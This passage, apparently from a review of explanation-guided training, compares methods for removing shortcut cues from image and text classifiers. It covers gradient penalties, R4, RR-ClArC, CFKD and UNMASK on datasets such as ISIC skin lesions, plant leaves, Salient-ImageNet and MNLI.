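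It also changes the comparison with planted cues. The gradient penalty brought accuracy back to between 92 and 99 per cent on Decoy MNIST, depending on the network, compared with 67.5 per cent for the worst group on ISIC. Much of this gap may come from the difficulty of the task. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of two group accuracies, so it cannot exceed their mean. If the networks were no better at recognising lesions than the unguided one, their worst-group accuracy could not have been much above 68 per cent, even if they dropped the shortcut completely. Task difficulty could also explain why the gradient penalty reached only 68.3 per cent on the worst group when Ghitu and colleagues planted patches in other skin images.

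### Incomplete masks and a missing group

Some reliance on the patch remained. When Heo and colleagues removed the patch, the accuracy of a network trained with interval bounds and the gradient penalty fell from 99.6 to 82.5 per cent. They did not run this test on an unguided network, so it cannot show how much the training had reduced reliance.

The masks may be part of the reason. Only images with a patch have a mask. These make up about 45 per cent of the collection, and all of them are non-cancerous. If the network treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, the shortcut also affects images without a patch, where the penalty has no patch pixels to act on. In Decoy MNIST, every training image has a square, so every image can have a mask.

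Image scale may be a second cue. Heo and colleagues note that patched images are consistently at a smaller scale than the others and may be easier to classify even without the patch. A network that had learned this difference could keep classifying these lesions as non-cancerous after it stopped relying on the patch. Training with the masks would not discourage this, because the masks mark only the patch.

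The most serious gap is that the collection has no cancerous lesions with a patch. A network that relies on patches would be most dangerous on such lesions, because it could classify a cancer as harmless, but none of the group accuracies covers this case.

### R4 and the plant leaves

The leaf photographs contain a different kind of cue. About half of the leaves have a disease that causes black spots, but Schramowski and colleagues found that ordinary networks also use the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The masks mark this background. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so their main test was the one with an average-colour background.

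On this test, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worse of the two classes from 54.8 to 68.2 per cent, although average accuracy rose by only about a point. Combining the penalty with interval bounds raised average accuracy from 71.3 to 81.7 per cent and accuracy on the worse class to 80.1 per cent. Here, unlike on ISIC, guidance made networks better at the task when the cue was gone.

The test favours methods that alter the background in training, since it alters the same region. The tests with background noise support the result, but they favour these methods for the same reason. Under the strongest noise, where the gradient penalty alone had made almost no difference, adding worst-case search raised accuracy from about 56 to 67.5 per cent.

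Heo and colleagues also drew heat maps with SmoothGrad. With the gradient penalty, all the highlighted features were on the leaf, but they were concentrated in a small area, probably because the penalty had smoothed the network too much. Although the highlighting had moved to the right object, accuracy on the worst class was about 12 points lower than with the combination.

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4, the penalty on gradients throughout a region around each example, on both datasets. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

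| Method | ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 82.0 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 64.8 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 83.3 / 70.9 | 76.5 / 76.0 |
| R4 with random samples | 87.3 / 78.2 | 67.2 / 66.5 |
| R4 with search | 85.7 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| R4 with interval bounds | 85.4 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

Results on planted cues did not reliably predict which version would work best on real data. The interval version was the best on both planted image datasets and on leaves, but the version with random samples did better on ISIC. On leaves, the random-sample version had lower average accuracy than training without guidance, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points.

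The gradients differed even more from those on planted data. On the planted skin patches, R4 with interval bounds cut the range of possible gradients on the cue to 0.3 per cent of the range for the rest of the image. On ISIC the figure was 84 per cent, against 93 per cent without guidance, and on leaves it was 91 per cent with or without R4. The method improved accuracy on both ISIC and leaves, but by this measure it did not selectively suppress the cue, which it had done on planted data.

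### Photographs with several marked regions

Salient-ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs in which people have approved masks for the relevant and irrelevant regions of each class. Heo and colleagues used about 600 images from six classes, such as gorillas and dragonflies. They compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy after adding noise to the irrelevant regions:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | With noise | Relative core sensitivity |
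|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.4 | 87.5 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3 | 82.2 | 52.5 |
| Worst-case search | 93.8 | 90.2 | 58.7 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 94.6 | 93.8 | 65.0 |

With the gradient penalty, noise lowered the network's accuracy by 6 points instead of 9. But the penalty had already lowered accuracy by 8 points without noise, so the network was still less accurate with noise than the unguided one. A network can therefore have a higher relative core sensitivity and still make worse predictions. The test set has only about 150 images, so one image changes accuracy by about 0.7 points.

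In Ghitu and colleagues' version of this experiment, R4 with search raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5 without lowering accuracy from 99.1 per cent. Neither experiment shows how well the networks would perform on photographs where the misleading objects or backgrounds are no longer correlated with the class.

### Corrections that do not need pixel masks

Researchers outside explanation-based training have developed other ways to correct shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods from several research communities on the same biased networks. They did not test the gradient penalty on pixels or CDEP. The five methods were:

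- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue.
- Group DRO trains the network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the cue, and removes that component from every image.
- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction $v$ and penalises $(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, the squared gradient of the output $f$ along it, where $a$ stands for the activations.
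- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher says that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

RR-ClArC is closest to the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it requires labels for which images contain the cue rather than masks showing where the cue is. One way to find the direction that represents the cue in the model's activations is to take images from a single class and subtract the average activations of those without the cue from the average of those with it. The method can therefore penalise reliance on a colour cast, which no pixel mask can separate from the object.

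Most of the datasets had a planted cue or a real correlation that Delzer and Bender had strengthened by selecting images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98 per cent of images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, in per cent, when the methods received the true group labels:

| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
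|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, planted watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Hair colour, gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue, hospital colour, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, hospital colour, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

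CFKD did best in six of Delzer and Bender's nine settings, and they conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The follicle dataset is the only one whose natural correlation they left unchanged. On it, CFKD beat DFR, which uses no explanations, by 1.2 points on a test set of only about 150 images. On the asymmetric tissue images, where the cue was less strongly tied to the class, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC helped.

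The methods were also tested under different conditions. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, which a practitioner would not have. A person could act as the teacher instead, but with four edited pictures for each of 1,000 images, they would have to judge 4,000 pictures. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had only 32 training images in every dataset except the follicles, and the networks usually classified those images perfectly already.

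Delzer and Bender then replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy, a method that groups images with similar heat maps. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings, and someone nearly always had to draw the groups by hand. For the watermark, only 20 per cent of the images in one small group belonged in it. With these labels, RR-ClArC's score on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below that of the uncorrected network.

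SpRAy also picked up unplanned cues. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture, and faces by background colour. Both cues could have been real shortcuts in these small datasets, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them, so they could not test whether the models still used them after the intended cue was corrected.

Choosing between trained models was difficult even with true labels, because the smallest groups outside the follicle dataset had only two validation images each. One extra correct answer in such a group raised average group accuracy by 12.5 points. This difficulty is a more realistic version of the problem of choosing $\lambda$ without unbiased data.

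### Finding and testing a text shortcut

In text, a candidate cue can be a rule that a program checks in every example. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use this to search for shortcuts that nobody has planted. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
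2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A further test looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for its usual label then falls significantly.

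They applied this to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59 per cent of the pairs with it would be. But the ratio describes the data, and a classifier may not use the word.

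An invented pair shows how the last step tests this. The first sentence is "The shop is open every day", and the second changes as follows:

> The shop never opens.
>
> The shop is always closed.

Both versions contradict the first sentence, but only one contains "never". If the classifier's probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.70 after the edit, the word probably contributed to its answer.

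Of ten candidate patterns, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. BERT relied on patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use, so the correlation in the data did not determine what each model learned. For film-review sentiment, no candidates passed, and correcting for them did not help.

This is close to the tests researchers run on planted cues, but the edits are less exact. Swapping "#0" for "#1" changes one token, whereas rewriting a sentence can change its style, length or familiarity. The usual procedure also removes all the patterns in an example together, so the effect of one may be attributed to another. The check on meaning depends on a language model's judgement.

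Ravuru and Srivastava correct the classifiers by using the confirmed patterns as group labels for DFR. Accuracy on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts in this task, rose by up to 12.6 points. On a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1 per cent, the same as with labels assigned by people. Ravuru and Srivastava do not use the patterns to penalise explanations. A program could mark "never" wherever it appears, so a penalty would be possible for that shortcut. It would be harder for another confirmed shortcut, the overlap in words between the two sentences, because the overlap doesn't depend on any single word and the same words are part of the real evidence.

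### Findings that recur

Two findings from planted data also appeared on real images. Lower accuracy on Salient-ImageNet and a lower average on ISIC suggest that the gradient penalty alone can weaken useful features. Combining the penalty with training on altered cues works better than using it alone, with clear gains on leaves and smaller, less certain ones on ISIC. CDEP, which failed on the half-image digits, also did not improve the worst class on leaves, and its heat maps there still highlighted the background.

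The near-complete recovery seen on corner squares has not appeared on ISIC or the leaves. Such a recovery would be hard to recognise there, because nobody knows how well the same network would do on equally varied images without the cue. Ghitu and colleagues tested damaged masks only on planted squares and patches. Heo and colleagues did not train with deliberately useless masks, so their gains on real data could include a general effect of the extra loss.

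With real data, it is also harder to tell whether training has changed a model's behaviour or only its explanations. On ISIC, Friedrich and colleagues almost eliminated attribution on the patches without any change in test accuracy, but they did not report what happened when only the patch changed. A full randomised-cue test would need images of cancerous lesions with patches. The collection has none, so researchers would have to add the patches themselves, and the test would again rely on a planted cue.
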